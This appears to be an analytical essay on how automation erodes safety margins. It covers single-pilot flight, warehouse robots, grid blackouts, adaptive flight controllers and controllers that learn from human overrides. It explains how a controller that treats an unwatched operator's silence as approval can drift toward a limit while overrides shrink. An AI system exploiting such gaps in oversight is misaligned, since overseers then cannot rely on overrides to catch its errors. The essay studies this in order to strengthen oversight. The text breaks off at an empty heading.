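Long-haul airliners carry three or four pilots so that two can fly while the others rest. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone during cruise, which would let two pilots fly some routes that now need three. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this arrangement, which it calls extended minimum crew operations. The study found in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two. The concerns included the lone pilot falling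 ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up.

Autopilots have handled most of the cruise for decades. That makes it possible to propose that one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests, but it doesn't explain why the proposal comes now. Saving on crew costs is an obvious motive. Automation would have to replace the second pilot's judgement when something fails. Air France 447 doesn't show how much protection a second pilot provides, because the crew crashed even though the second copilot noticed the climb. But the captain returned from his rest only after the aircraft had stalled, which suggests that a resting colleague may arrive too late.

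Airlines have made a similar cut before, with no obvious harm. Many older airliners carried a flight engineer to monitor the engines and other systems. As computers took over this work, manufacturers designed cockpits for two, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely. Airline accident rates continued to fall over the following decades, although better engines, training and navigation could have offset some harm from the smaller crew. Automation had taken over most of the flight engineer's job, but it does much less of the job of a pilot who is there to catch a colleague's mistakes.

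### More output in warehouses and software

Warehouses can turn a safety gain into a faster pace of work without cutting staff. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The robots bring shelves of goods to workers, who walk and carry less. Robots were associated with about 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more minor ones. The researchers think workers at the robotic warehouses face more repetitive tasks and higher productivity targets.

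Whether that makes a warehouse safer depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a minor one. Suppose a warehouse had 40 severe and 60 minor injuries a year, and with robots it had 24 severe and about 106 minor ones. The total would rise from 100 to 130, but this would still be an improvement if one severe injury is worse than about three minor ones. The robots make a faster pace possible, but managers set the targets and could ask for fewer items an hour while keeping the reduction in severe injuries. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to automation causing the change, because the machines also determine how quickly the next item arrives.

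More output doesn't always come with measurable harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) studied 802 software developers whose output of pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The rate at which people later reverted changes stayed flat, though one would expect it to rise if quality had collapsed.

A flat revert rate is only partly reassuring. If the rate is per pull request and 2 percent of changes go wrong, a team that goes from 100 changes a month to 200 has to undo about four instead of two. People also revert only the mistakes they notice, and a security flaw can sit in the code for years. If the same reviewers have to check twice as many changes, each change gets half as much of their time. A flat revert rate doesn't show whether the reviewers had time to spare or have stopped catching rare, serious errors.

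### How upgrades can push a grid toward its limits

Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson, David Newman and colleagues built a model of a power grid in which margins shrink without anyone becoming more willing to take risks. On each simulated day, demand varies a little around a slowly rising trend, and lines sometimes fail at random. The model then recalculates how power flows through the remaining lines. Overloaded lines may also fail, which shifts more power to neighbouring lines, and the process repeats until no more lines fail. After a blackout, engineers slightly increase the capacity of the lines that were overloaded.

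When blackouts are rare, engineers upgrade few lines, and growing demand uses up the grid's spare capacity. As blackouts become more common, they upgrade more lines, until capacity catches up with demand. The grid settles near a critical point, where a single failure can cause anything from a brief local outage to a collapse of most of the system.

A simplified version with one line shows why better equipment may not help for long. If demand grows by a fraction *g* each year and every upgrade multiplies capacity by *m*, capacity keeps pace with demand only when the number of upgrades a year is

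ln(1 + *g*) / ln(*m*)

If demand grows by 2 percent a year and each upgrade adds half a percent to capacity, the line needs about four upgrades a year. If engineers upgrade it only when it gets into trouble, it must get into trouble about four times a year. If they then install equipment that halves the chance of trouble at any given load, upgrades become too rare to keep up with demand, and the line runs closer to its limit each year until trouble is back to about four times a year. The upgrade rule produces this result, which looks like Wilde's risk homeostasis although nobody in the model has a target level of risk.

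In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), Carreras and colleagues tested ways of reducing blackouts. In one test, they assumed that operators could prevent overloaded lines from failing as long as only a few were overloaded at once. Small blackouts became less frequent, but large ones became more frequent. Small blackouts had been prompting upgrades, so fewer of these blackouts meant fewer upgrades, and more of the grid ran near its limit. When more lines became overloaded than the operators could handle, the neighbouring lines had little spare capacity for the extra power.

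The main evidence for the model is that its blackouts resemble those in North American records, where very large ones are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Storms of very different sizes could produce a similar pattern, so the resemblance is only moderate support. Real companies also forecast demand years ahead instead of waiting for a blackout before they build a line. This weakens the loop to the extent that the forecasts are good and somebody pays for the line. Even in the model, engineers add power plants when the generating margin falls too low, without waiting for a failure. If they upgraded lines in the same way, preventing small blackouts would no longer remove the signal to build.

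## What does a controller learn when nobody overrides it?

A controller that learns from its operator's corrections can lose its warning signal, as the engineers in the blackout model did. Overrides can stop either because the controller has stopped making mistakes or because the operator has stopped catching them.

Most research on this kind of learning comes from robotics. A robot acts while a person watches and takes over when necessary. At each step, the system logs the situation, the robot's action and any action by the person. An algorithm then uses the log to update the robot's policy, and the cycle repeats. People usually correct only a minority of steps, so what the robot learns depends heavily on how the algorithm treats the steps at which nobody intervened.

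### How algorithms treat an uncorrected action

Earlier methods such as HG-DAgger learned only from the steps in which the person was in control. A robot car trained that way could learn to recover from a skid without learning to avoid one. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) therefore also uses the steps in which the person did not intervene. It assumes that the person leaves the robot alone while its behaviour seems "good enough" to them and takes over as soon as it doesn't. The algorithm labels the steps just before an override as bad and the earlier ones as good enough. It also trains the robot to copy what the person did after taking over. In a driving task, the robot learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control.

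The method learns quickly because periods without an override are common, but it relies on the operator reacting at once. If the grid operator is busy with other lines while this one runs at 860 megawatts all afternoon, the method counts the whole afternoon as good enough.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot a negative reward when someone overrides it and zero otherwise, so the robot learns to avoid overrides. An advantage is that the person only has to recognise a poor action, not be good at the task. But when nobody is watching, the robot gets zero, the highest possible reward, whatever it does.

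*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) takes a more cautious approach. It treats robot actions that nobody overrides as acceptable but doesn't train the robot to copy them, because some may have led to the next override. When a person does override the robot, the algorithm gives the person's action a value of +1 and the robot action it replaced a value of −1. An action that isn't overridden takes its value from the situation it leads to, so it gets a low value if it tends to end in an override. With this method, a real four-legged robot and a real wheeled delivery robot learned practical tasks, such as following a person, within 15 minutes. Someone supervised them throughout, which is much easier for 15 minutes than for a year of shifts.

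Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to model why a person stays silent. They point out that people are more likely to stop a robot arm that is about to hit a glass jar than one about to hit a plastic jar. In their model, the probability of an override is

Φ(value of the person's own action − value of the action she expects from the robot − *c*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *c* reflects the effort of intervening. If the person's action would be better by 2 units and *c* is 1, she intervenes 84 percent of the time. If she also has to phone someone to explain, and *c* rises to 3, she intervenes only 16 percent of the time. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of approval when overriding takes more effort.

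The model also allows for misplaced trust, because it uses the action the person expects, which may be better than the one the robot takes. But it has no term for whether she is watching. The formula implies that she will almost certainly override an action that is bad enough, but if she looks at the screen 30 percent of the time, she can immediately override at most about 30 percent of bad actions, however bad they are. Designers could multiply the formula's result by the probability that she is watching, but they would have to know that probability.

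### Many policies avoid overrides

Even an attentive operator may not give the controller enough information. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses the set of all policies that minimise overrides. This set contains only the best policy if the supervisor overrides every action except the best one, but if she overrides only one dangerous action, it contains many policies, some of them useless. In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. A controller trained only to avoid overrides, as in *RLIF*, learned to stay away from the ground.

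The paper's own method, RIFT, also penalises the controller for departing from its starting policy. In the same test, the controller learned to land. The method works only if the starting policy contains useful information about the task. When the starting policy had been trained only on overrides, the controller hardly improved.

Suppose the grid operator overrides any load above 880 megawatts. A policy that carries 500 megawatts and one that carries 875 both avoid overrides, so avoiding them gives the controller no reason to prefer either. If engineers also reward the controller for delivering power, it will choose 875. The operator meant only to stop loads she found unacceptable, but the line now runs just below that level every day. A penalty for departing from the original 800-megawatt policy would hold the load down, unless engineers measured each update against last month's policy,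 which could let the load rise gradually.

### How much does silence reveal?

Suppose one action in ten is bad, and the operator overrides every bad action she sees and no good ones. If she watches 90 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 actions she overrides 90 of the 100 bad ones and misses 10. Of the 910 actions she doesn't override, 1.1 percent are bad. If she watches 30 percent of the time, she misses 70 bad actions, and 7.2 percent of the actions she doesn't override are bad.

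| Time spent watching | Overrides per 1,000 actions | Silent actions | Bad silent actions | Chance that a silent action is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 90 | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 60% | 60 | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 30% | 30 | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If the designers assume she watches 90 percent of the time but she watches only 30 percent, their estimate is too low by a factor of more than six.

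The error is larger if designers also use the overrides to estimate how often the controller goes wrong. When the operator's attention falls from 90 to 30 percent, overrides fall from 90 to 30 per 1,000 actions. Designers who think she still catches 90 percent of bad actions would conclude that there were only about 33 and that she missed three. They would estimate a 0.3 percent chance that an action she didn't override was bad, when the true chance is 21 times that. They would also believe that the controller now made a third as many mistakes as before, although its error rate had not changed.

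The operator also has to recognise a bad action when she sees it, and on a mild day 860 megawatts may look just as safe as 800. If she watches 90 percent of the time but recognises a thin margin only one time in three, she catches 30 percent of such errors.

More data helps if her lapses are independent. Suppose the controller chooses the same questionable load on ten days, and each day she has a separate 30 percent chance of checking it. Ten days without an override then reduce the probability that the load is bad from 10 percent to 0.3 percent. If there is instead a 30 percent chance that she checks this line every day and a 70 percent chance that she never does, the probability is 7.2 percent after one day without an override and still 7.2 percent after a thousand.

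Pronovost and colleagues tested independent lapses in the moon-landing simulation. When the supervisor missed 90 percent of the steps that called for an override, RIFT still succeeded in 99 percent of runs. With 99 percent missed, it succeeded in 95 percent. The success rate of the controller that only avoided overrides fell from 66 percent with no misses to 20 percent. Random misses reduce the average penalty for a bad action, but the controller can still learn to avoid the action as long as some penalty remains.

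This is good evidence that a learning controller can cope with an operator who misses a lot at random. It is much weaker evidence that the controller can cope with one who never checks the line at night, because bad actions at night then carry no penalty. The second kind of lapse seems more likely in a control room, where operators check less when they trust the automation or have other work.

### When do people actually intervene?

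The supervisors in many of these experiments were computer programs. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied human supervisors. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, in 24 runs totaling about 200,000 recorded steps. The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they left it alone. People took over mainly when the robot had stopped making progress over the previous steps.

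A model based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on bad actions, but it still predicted them poorly. It identified 61 percent of the steps at which people intervened, and only 17.5 percent of its predicted interventions were correct.

Many of the corrections were poor, too. In 30 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up farther from completing the task. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. An override is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than most of these algorithms assume.

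The sample was only eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely. Their job was to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the main finding may partly reflect how they understood the task. If it does apply to grid operators, they may not override a controller that is using up the safety margin, because it doesn't stall and it delivers more power every month.

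People's corrections also depend on how good the robot is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes in matching holes. Without corrections, the robot would have failed 75 percent of the time for half of the participants and 25 percent for the others. Participants missed 2.8 percent of the better robot's failures and 11.3 percent of the worse robot's, although the researchers had expected them to trust the better robot and miss more of its failures. Participants also made more unnecessary corrections to the better robot.

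Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard than a weak one. Effort could also explain the result, because people made corrections by pushing the robot's arm, and the weak robot needed 48 corrections while the better one needed 16.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments on complacency, in which people missed failures while busy with other tasks. Wang and colleagues' participants had nothing else to do and believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded. Even the better robot failed one time in four, so they had many failures to catch. A grid controller that makes one mistake a month would be much harder to supervise.

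Wang and colleagues also advise designers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when a robot is competent. They report that 7.1 percent of uncorrected attempts by the better robot were failures, compared with 4.1 percent for the worse one. But these figures don't fit their own miss rates. In 1,000 attempts, the worse robot would fail 750 times, and people would leave about 85 of those failures and 245 of the 250 successes uncorrected. Failures would therefore make up about 26 percent of its uncorrected attempts. The same calculation for the better robot gives about 1 percent. If the miss rates are right, the advice is backwards, and silence was much better evidence of success for the competent robot, largely because it failed less often.

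### Ways to avoid misreading silence

Designers could have a controller treat the absence of an override as approval only when there is evidence that someone was watching. A thermostat that learns from its owners' adjustments needs a rule like this, because nobody turns up the heating in an empty house. It could use a motion sensor to identify which hours to ignore, and lights that learn from their users could use the same sensor.

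In the worked example, suppose the operator watches 30 percent of the time and the system records exactly when. Of the 970 silent actions, she watched 270, and none of those are bad. She didn't watch the other 700, and 10 percent of them are bad, the same rate as with no operator. The update should use only the 270 actions she watched.

Real evidence of attention is less exact. An open display doesn't show that anyone is looking at it, and an operator can satisfy an attention check without paying attention, as the Tesla drivers did. If she looks at the display only half the time it is open, 5.3 percent of the actions she doesn't override in that time are bad, so the controller should give those actions less weight.

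Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating a person's capacity from the conditions they work in. Their example is a submarine technician who reviews cybersecurity alerts while doing other jobs. If the submarine was tracking more than 15 other vessels or objects, for instance, the system would rate the technician's workload as high and show fewer low-value alerts. A grid company could use a similar estimate, based on open alarms and the number of lines each operator supervises, to give less weight to a lack of overrides during busy hours. Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that such conditions predict how well people review alerts, but they haven't tested this.

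They also want the system to record everything it handles without human review, and to make people review some items at regular intervals. Random reviews would show how far to trust silence without measuring attention. Suppose an engineer checks 200 silent actions chosen at random. About two should be bad if the operator has been watching 90 percent of the time, compared with about 14 if she has been watching 30 percent of the time. Chance is unlikely to hide a difference that large. Rare errors are harder to find this way. If one silent action in 1,000 is bad, 200 reviews have an 82 percent chance of finding none.

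The reviewer also needs better information than the operator had, because someone who sees the same screen from the same mild day will probably approve 860 megawatts too.

Another approach is to make mistakes easier to see. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the supervisor sees where the robot is heading, so she can intervene before it gets into trouble. The algorithm also applies each correction to the situations the robot would have reached next. A grid display could show what would happen to the line if the wind dropped or a neighbouring line failed. This would help an operator who is looking at the screen, but it would also make her job easier, and the company might respond by giving her another line to supervise.

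The most direct remedy is to judge the controller by results that don't depend on the operator. Teegavarapu and colleagues reward their robot for completing the task, whether or not anyone intervenes, so a failure that nobody corrects still counts as a failure. Overrides add a bonus that encourages the robot to explore what people showed it, and the bonus matters less as overrides become rarer. In one test, two robot arms put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 percent of attempts with this method and in none with the best alternative. But the alternative also used a task reward, so the result doesn't show how much that reward helped.

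For the transmission line, failures are too rare to be a useful measure, so the company would do better to measure the margin, which is how much more power the line could carry before it failed. It could estimate the margin from the temperature of the wires and the state of the neighbouring lines, and penalise the controller whenever it was too low. Running the line at 860 megawatts on a hot afternoon, with only 40 to spare, would then count against the controller even if nothing went wrong and the operator never looked.

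## Can mutual adaptation use up margins faster than either side alone?

A controller that treats silence as approval may raise the load, and the operator may then become more relaxed or more careful in response. A small model can show when the two adaptations together reduce the margin by more than the sum of their separate effects. The model's numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

### A model with two variables

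On a hot, windless day, the transmission line fails at 900 megawatts, so a load of 800 leaves a margin of 100. Let *h* be the part of this margin that the operator has used, for example by agreeing to requests for more load. Let *c* be the part that the controller has used through its updates. The line then carries 800 + *h* + *c* megawatts. Both start at zero and move toward a target:

*h* moves toward *h*₀ + *a* × *c*

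*c* moves toward *c*₀ + *b* × *h*

The operator would use *h*₀ megawatts if the controller used none, and the controller would use *c*₀ if she used none. For each megawatt the controller has used, the operator's target changes by *a* megawatts. For each megawatt she has used, the controller's target changes by *b* megawatts. Each moves toward its target faster when the gap is larger, and would close about 63 percent of the gap to a fixed target in one unit of time.

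They come to rest when both have reached their targets:

*h* = (*h*₀ + *a* × *c*₀) / (1 − *ab*)

*c* = (*c*₀ + *b* × *h*₀) / (1 − *ab*)

This works only if *ab* is below 1. If *a* and *b* are both positive and *ab* is 1 or more, the load keeps rising until something outside the model stops it. In the table, *h*₀ and *c*₀ are both 10.

| *a* | *b* | Operator uses | Controller uses | Total used | Time until 15 are used |
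|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.81 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 1.63 |

*Amounts in megawatts at rest, except in the last column, which is in units of time.*

In the first row, neither side responds to the other, so the total is the sum of what each uses alone. In the second row, each side responds to the other's 10 megawatts by using 5 more, then to those 5 by using another 2.5, and so on, until each has used 20. When each side uses 0.8 megawatts more for every megawatt the other uses, they use the whole margin, and the line carries 900 megawatts. In the last row, the operator becomes more careful as the controller takes more. Together they use 16 megawatts, which is more than either would use alone but less than the sum of what each would use alone.

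The two responses don't change how fast the margin shrinks at first, because neither side has anything to respond to when *h* and *c* are both zero. The loss begins at 20 megawatts per unit of time in every row, and the rows differ only later. If one unit is a year, the pair in the second row uses 15 megawatts in about 11 months, compared with almost 17 months in the first row.

A short trial would therefore reveal very little. After three months, the losses in the first, second and third rows are 4.4, 4.7 and 4.9 megawatts. Nobody could tell these apart on a real line, where the load changes with the weather, yet one pair will stop at 820 megawatts and another at 900. After two years, the losses are 17, 25 and 33 megawatts, which are much easier to tell apart.

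### Does the operator relax or become careful?

The operator's response, *a*, is likely to be positive when a thinner margin looks like smooth running. Her trust grows with each uneventful day, so she accepts more load or checks less. It is likely to be negative when she can notice the margin shrinking, perhaps because the display shows wire temperature or an alarm sounds more often. The controller's response, *b*, is positive if it treats a lack of overrides as approval. Engineers could make it zero by leaving the operator's behaviour out of the controller's updates, or negative by having the controller keep a larger margin when she checks less.

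A company could estimate *a* by randomly assigning similar lines to a fixed load of either 800 or 820 megawatts and recording how much additional load operators accept on each. If they accept 10 megawatts more on the lines that start at 820 than on the others, *a* is about 0.5. If they accept less on the lines that start at 820, *a* is negative.

The response may also change as the load rises, and a negative response protects the margin only if it begins at a low enough load. Suppose the operator is comfortable with anything up to 880 megawatts and objects strongly above that. The pair may then settle near 880, which leaves only 20 megawatts on a hot day.

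Incidents can push the load back down, but the effect may not last. Suppose the pair in the second row has settled at 40 megawatts, and a near miss frightens the operator into giving back all 20 of hers. If *a*, *b* and the starting targets stay the same, the total returns to 36 megawatts after 3.2 units of time. The effect lasts only if the incident changes how people or the controller respond, for example by prompting engineers to change what goes into the updates. If the first incident is the outage itself, the correction comes too late to prevent it.

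Delays do not change the resting point, but they can stop the pair from reaching it. A very wary operator might lower her target by 2 megawatts for each megawatt the controller uses, while the controller follows her one for one (*a* = −2, *b* = 1). Without delays, they settle with only about 3 megawatts of the margin used. But if each responds to the other after a delay of more than about 0.79 time units, the load swings more and more widely, because each correction comes after the situation has changed. When *ab* is between −1 and 1, no delay can cause these growing swings.

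### A pilot with an adaptive flight controller

Control engineers study a much faster version of this problem, in which a pilot steers an aircraft whose controller adjusts itself in flight. In model reference adaptive control, designers describe how the aircraft should respond to commands in what is called a reference model. The controller keeps comparing the aircraft's actual response with the model's and adjusts its own gains, which set how strongly it reacts, to reduce the difference.

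For commands that stay within limits, engineers can prove that the difference between the aircraft's motion and the reference model's shrinks to zero. But a pilot's commands depend on what the aircraft is doing. If the pilot overcorrects, the reference model receives those commands too, so its motion can swing more and more widely, and a controller that works perfectly will make the aircraft follow that motion.

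Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, in *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*, derived a stability condition for a pilot working with an adaptive controller. They model the pilot as a fixed rule with a reaction delay and a gain. A pilot with a gain of 0.5 responds to a lasting error of one degree with a command of half a degree. The gain must be below 1 for the pilot and controller to be stable at any delay. In their numerical example, gains of 0.5 and 0.95 met the full condition for this stability, while a gain of 1.05 did not. A pilot with a gain above 1 can still fly the aircraft safely if the delay is short, but some longer delay will make the system unstable.

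One example is a simulated Boeing 747 cruising at 40,000 feet. With one controller design, the aircraft was stable when the pilot reacted after 0.2 seconds but unstable when the pilot took 0.5 seconds. The designs differed in how heavily they penalised use of the controls. Designs with small or large penalties could be stable while those in between were not, so making a controller slightly gentler by raising the penalty could make a stable combination of pilot and controller unstable. Longer delays widened the range of unstable designs.

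This is good evidence that testing an adaptive controller without a person is not enough, at least if the model of the pilot is roughly right. It is much weaker evidence that learning makes the danger worse, because the simulated pilot doesn't adapt and the stability limit depends on the pilot and the reference model, not on anything the controller has to learn. A fixed controller that made the aircraft match the reference model perfectly would have the same limit.

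### When both sides adapt

Pilots change how they fly when an aircraft's response changes. According to the crossover model, a standard description of pilots' behaviour, they adjust so that pilot and aircraft together respond like a well-designed control system. If the aircraft becomes sluggish, for example, the pilot starts to anticipate more.

In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) turned this into a pilot model that adjusts itself when the aircraft's behaviour is uncertain. They proved that the model's errors shrink to zero for reaction delays up to some limit. They also tested its predictions of human behaviour against data from people using a joystick and a monitor. The aircraft in their proof has no adaptive controller, so only the pilot adapts.

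In *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (Habboush and Yildiz, 2022), both the pilot and the controller adapt. This makes the pilot's task harder, because the pilot must act on a prediction of where the aircraft will be one reaction time later while the controller is changing how it responds. The proof again holds only for delays up to some limit, and it shows that the adaptive pilot's errors stay bounded and end up in a limited region.

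The proof assumes a well-trained pilot who knows how the aircraft normally behaves and how long their own reaction delay is. It also limits how far the pilot can move the stick and sets fixed bounds on several of the quantities that the pilot and the controller adjust. So two adaptive sides can remain stable together under fairly demanding conditions. Habboush and Yildiz mention several flight tests in which pilots and adaptive controllers interacted badly, and think this helps explain why such controllers are still uncommon in piloted aircraft.

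Outside aviation, *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024) describes a similar problem for road-maintenance vehicles, where a person controls a mechanical arm while automation steers. To design the automation, engineers need to know the person's goal and how much effort the person will make. Varga calls this a chicken-or-egg problem because the person's behaviour also depends on the automation, so measurements taken before it was installed may be wrong afterwards.

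Varga's solution is to keep estimating the person's behaviour from recent data and redesign the automation as it runs. In one simulation, he made the simulated person care much less about errors in the arm's position, so their correction for a given error fell from 3.16 to 0.72 units. The system has to discount old data fast enough to detect such a change, but if it does so too fast, its estimates may never settle. Varga points out that this updating adds another feedback loop, whose stability engineers also have to check.

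The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Like the resting point in the two-variable model, this equilibrium can be stable but unsafe. If a higher load benefits both the operator and the controller, they may stay at an equilibrium at 890 megawatts because neither would gain by changing strategy alone.

### The loss of an X-15

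The X-15 was an experimental American rocket plane that carried pilots to the edge of space. On two of the three aircraft, pilots could choose the stabilising system's gain, which is how strongly it reacted. On the third, an adaptive controller called the MH-96 set the gain automatically, raising it as long as it detected no sign of instability and lowering it when oscillations began. This kept the gain about as high as it could go, which made the aircraft respond similarly in thin and dense air. Pilots generally rated its handling as good as that of the other two or better, especially during re-entry.

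NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, describes the aircraft's last flight, on 15 November 1967. The nose started to drift right during the climb, and Adams reached 266,000 feet. On the way down, the aircraft turned sideways and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and in a steep dive, but high enough to have a good chance of recovery.

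The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that doesn't die away. The control surfaces became more effective as the aircraft fell into denser air, so the controller needed to reduce its gain, but the oscillation prevented this. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the accident that killed Adams, in which the limit cycle starts 17 seconds before the aircraft began to break up. The control surfaces were swinging between their limits at 26 degrees per second.

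The original accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft turn off course because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. It also found that an electrical disturbance had degraded the control system and added to his workload, and that the MH-96 had caused the break-up. The board recommended showing the aircraft's heading in the control room and screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

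Barshi and his co-authors put more of the blame on equipment and management. Arcing in the motor of an experiment on the wing caused the electrical disturbance, and nobody had required environmental testing of that experiment. They concluded that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance and very likely could not recognise the problem. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the powered climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Ground staff had seen signs of trouble but kept telling him he was doing well, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground staff had aborted it.

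The adaptive controller was still part of the explanation. Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was near its maximum. Adams was supposed to switch the MH-96 off when he took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in very thin air, but he apparently forgot. Barshi and his co-authors think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

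*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few piloted aircraft have used such systems, so one such accident doesn't show how dangerous the systems are.

The accident is also only a partial example of mutual adaptation. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Adams took more risk because he trusted the MH-96, or that the two had gradually changed each other's behaviour. The aircraft was already spinning before the limit cycle began. The closer parallel with the grid is how the controller adjusted itself. The MH-96 raised its gain in the absence of oscillation, much as a learning controller can raise the load in the absence of overrides. Without signs of trouble, either can keep adjusting until it operates close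 to a limit.

### Showing how much capacity is left

One way to make the operator more careful as the margin shrinks is to tell her how much is left. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) tested this in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* using "capacity for maneuver", which is how far an aircraft's controls are from their limits. For example, an elevator using 75 percent of its range has 25 percent left for the next problem.

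In one experiment, an autopilot with fixed gains followed a moving target on a screen. The simulated aircraft's behaviour then changed abruptly, and a sound told the 15 participants, one of them a pilot, to take over with a joystick. The sound came immediately after the change, 1.1 seconds later or 5.5 seconds later. The 1.1-second delay was when a model based on remaining capacity predicted that a pilot would notice the problem.

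| When people took over | Tracking error | Rise in error around the failure | Remaining capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (autopilot alone) | 478 | not reported | 8.92 |
| After the late signal | 383 | 216 | 6.84 |
| After the immediate signal | 354 | 82 | 6.80 |
| After the capacity-based signal | 348 | 26 | 7.06 |

*All figures are on the researchers' own scales.*

The capacity-based signal gave the smoothest takeover but did not significantly reduce tracking error compared with the immediate signal. In a second test, with a milder failure and only three participants, the choice of signal made little difference to how smooth the takeover was.

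The autopilot had the most capacity left because it didn't use the controls enough to follow the target. Unused capacity alone is therefore not a measure of safety. A grid controller could likewise keep a large margin by delivering too little power to a city.

In another experiment, an adaptive autopilot flew a simulated F-16 while ten people supervised it. The controls' effectiveness dropped to 20 percent of normal, then to 15 percent. The participants could see the remaining capacity and adjusted a setting that kept the controls away from their limits but made the aircraft follow commands less closely. Eraslan and colleagues report that this left more capacity than three autopilots working alone and kept the aircraft closer to its intended path.

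The comparison doesn't show that a human supervisor was necessary. The participants had learned suitable settings for different failures during training, and could choose values from 1 to 20. One of the autopilots used the same kind of setting, but the researchers had fixed it at 50. Better settings may account for much of the improvement, and software might also be able to choose them. The experiment suggests that people can protect a reserve when they can see it and have a direct way to trade performance for it. Most grid operators would need both, since seeing a thin margin won't help much if their company doesn't let them reduce the load.

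### From seconds to months

Some of this theory should apply to an operator and a controller that adapt over months. A controller that is stable alone may not be stable with a person, however quickly or slowly the person responds. At any speed, the effects of their responses die out if each side responds only weakly to the other, but can build up if both respond strongly.

A stable system can still be unsafe, because its errors can stay bounded and still exceed the safety margin. In the two-variable model, the pair with responses of 0.8 is stable and approaches its resting point without oscillating, but that resting point is the load at which the line fails on a hot day. Pilots and their controllers usually get into trouble through growing swings, which are hard to miss, whereas the operator and the grid controller are more likely to drift slowly into trouble in one direction, without such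 a warning.

The pilot also gets much better feedback than the grid operator. When following a target, the pilot sees the error continuously, and the proofs depend on this. The grid operator may see the load continuously but not how close the system is to failure. If a display showed her this, her situation would be much closer to the pilot's, and the results on shared control would be more relevant.

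How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the operator and the controller adapt. Half a second matters to a pilot because an aircraft can move a long way in that time. If the operator and the controller take about a year to adjust, a month's wait for the next update is a small delay, but a three-year wait for a day hot enough to show that the load is unsafe is a very long one. Updating the controller every day would not shorten that wait.

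The operator's response probably can't be treated as fixed either. The pilot in Yucelen and colleagues' analysis follows the same rule throughout, which is reasonable for a manoeuvre that lasts a minute. But over several years, the company may change the operator's bonus, give her more lines or replace her. Even the adaptive pilot models assume that the pilot already knows how the aircraft normally behaves when he starts, whereas a new operator may learn what is normal from the load she inherits.

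This last difference could remove the resting point altogether. Suppose the controller is fixed and a line carries 800 megawatts. If each new operator regards the load she inherits as normal and gradually accepts 10 megawatts more, the line will carry 850 megawatts after five changes of staff.

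## Does repeated retraining settle at a safe point?

Machine-learning researchers have worked out when a model that keeps retraining on data it has influenced will stop changing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic theory. In the paper, a prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In one example, a bank expects a customer to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. When the bank next trains its model, its records include defaults that the last model helped to cause.

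A learning controller on the transmission line can have the same problem. Suppose each monthly update sets the load to the average that operators accepted the month before. Suppose also that, in megawatts above 800, they accept 10 plus half the controller's last setting. A controller that starts at 0 moves to 10, then 15, then 17.5, halving its distance from 20 each month. At 20, operators accept 10 + 10 = 20, so the next update changes nothing.

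Suppose an engineer who knew the state of the wires and the neighbouring lines would have chosen 12 megawatts. The controller matches its operators perfectly but is still 8 megawatts too high. Resetting it to 12 would help only briefly, because operators would then accept 16, the next update would copy them, and the load would climb back to 820.

### Stable, optimal and safe

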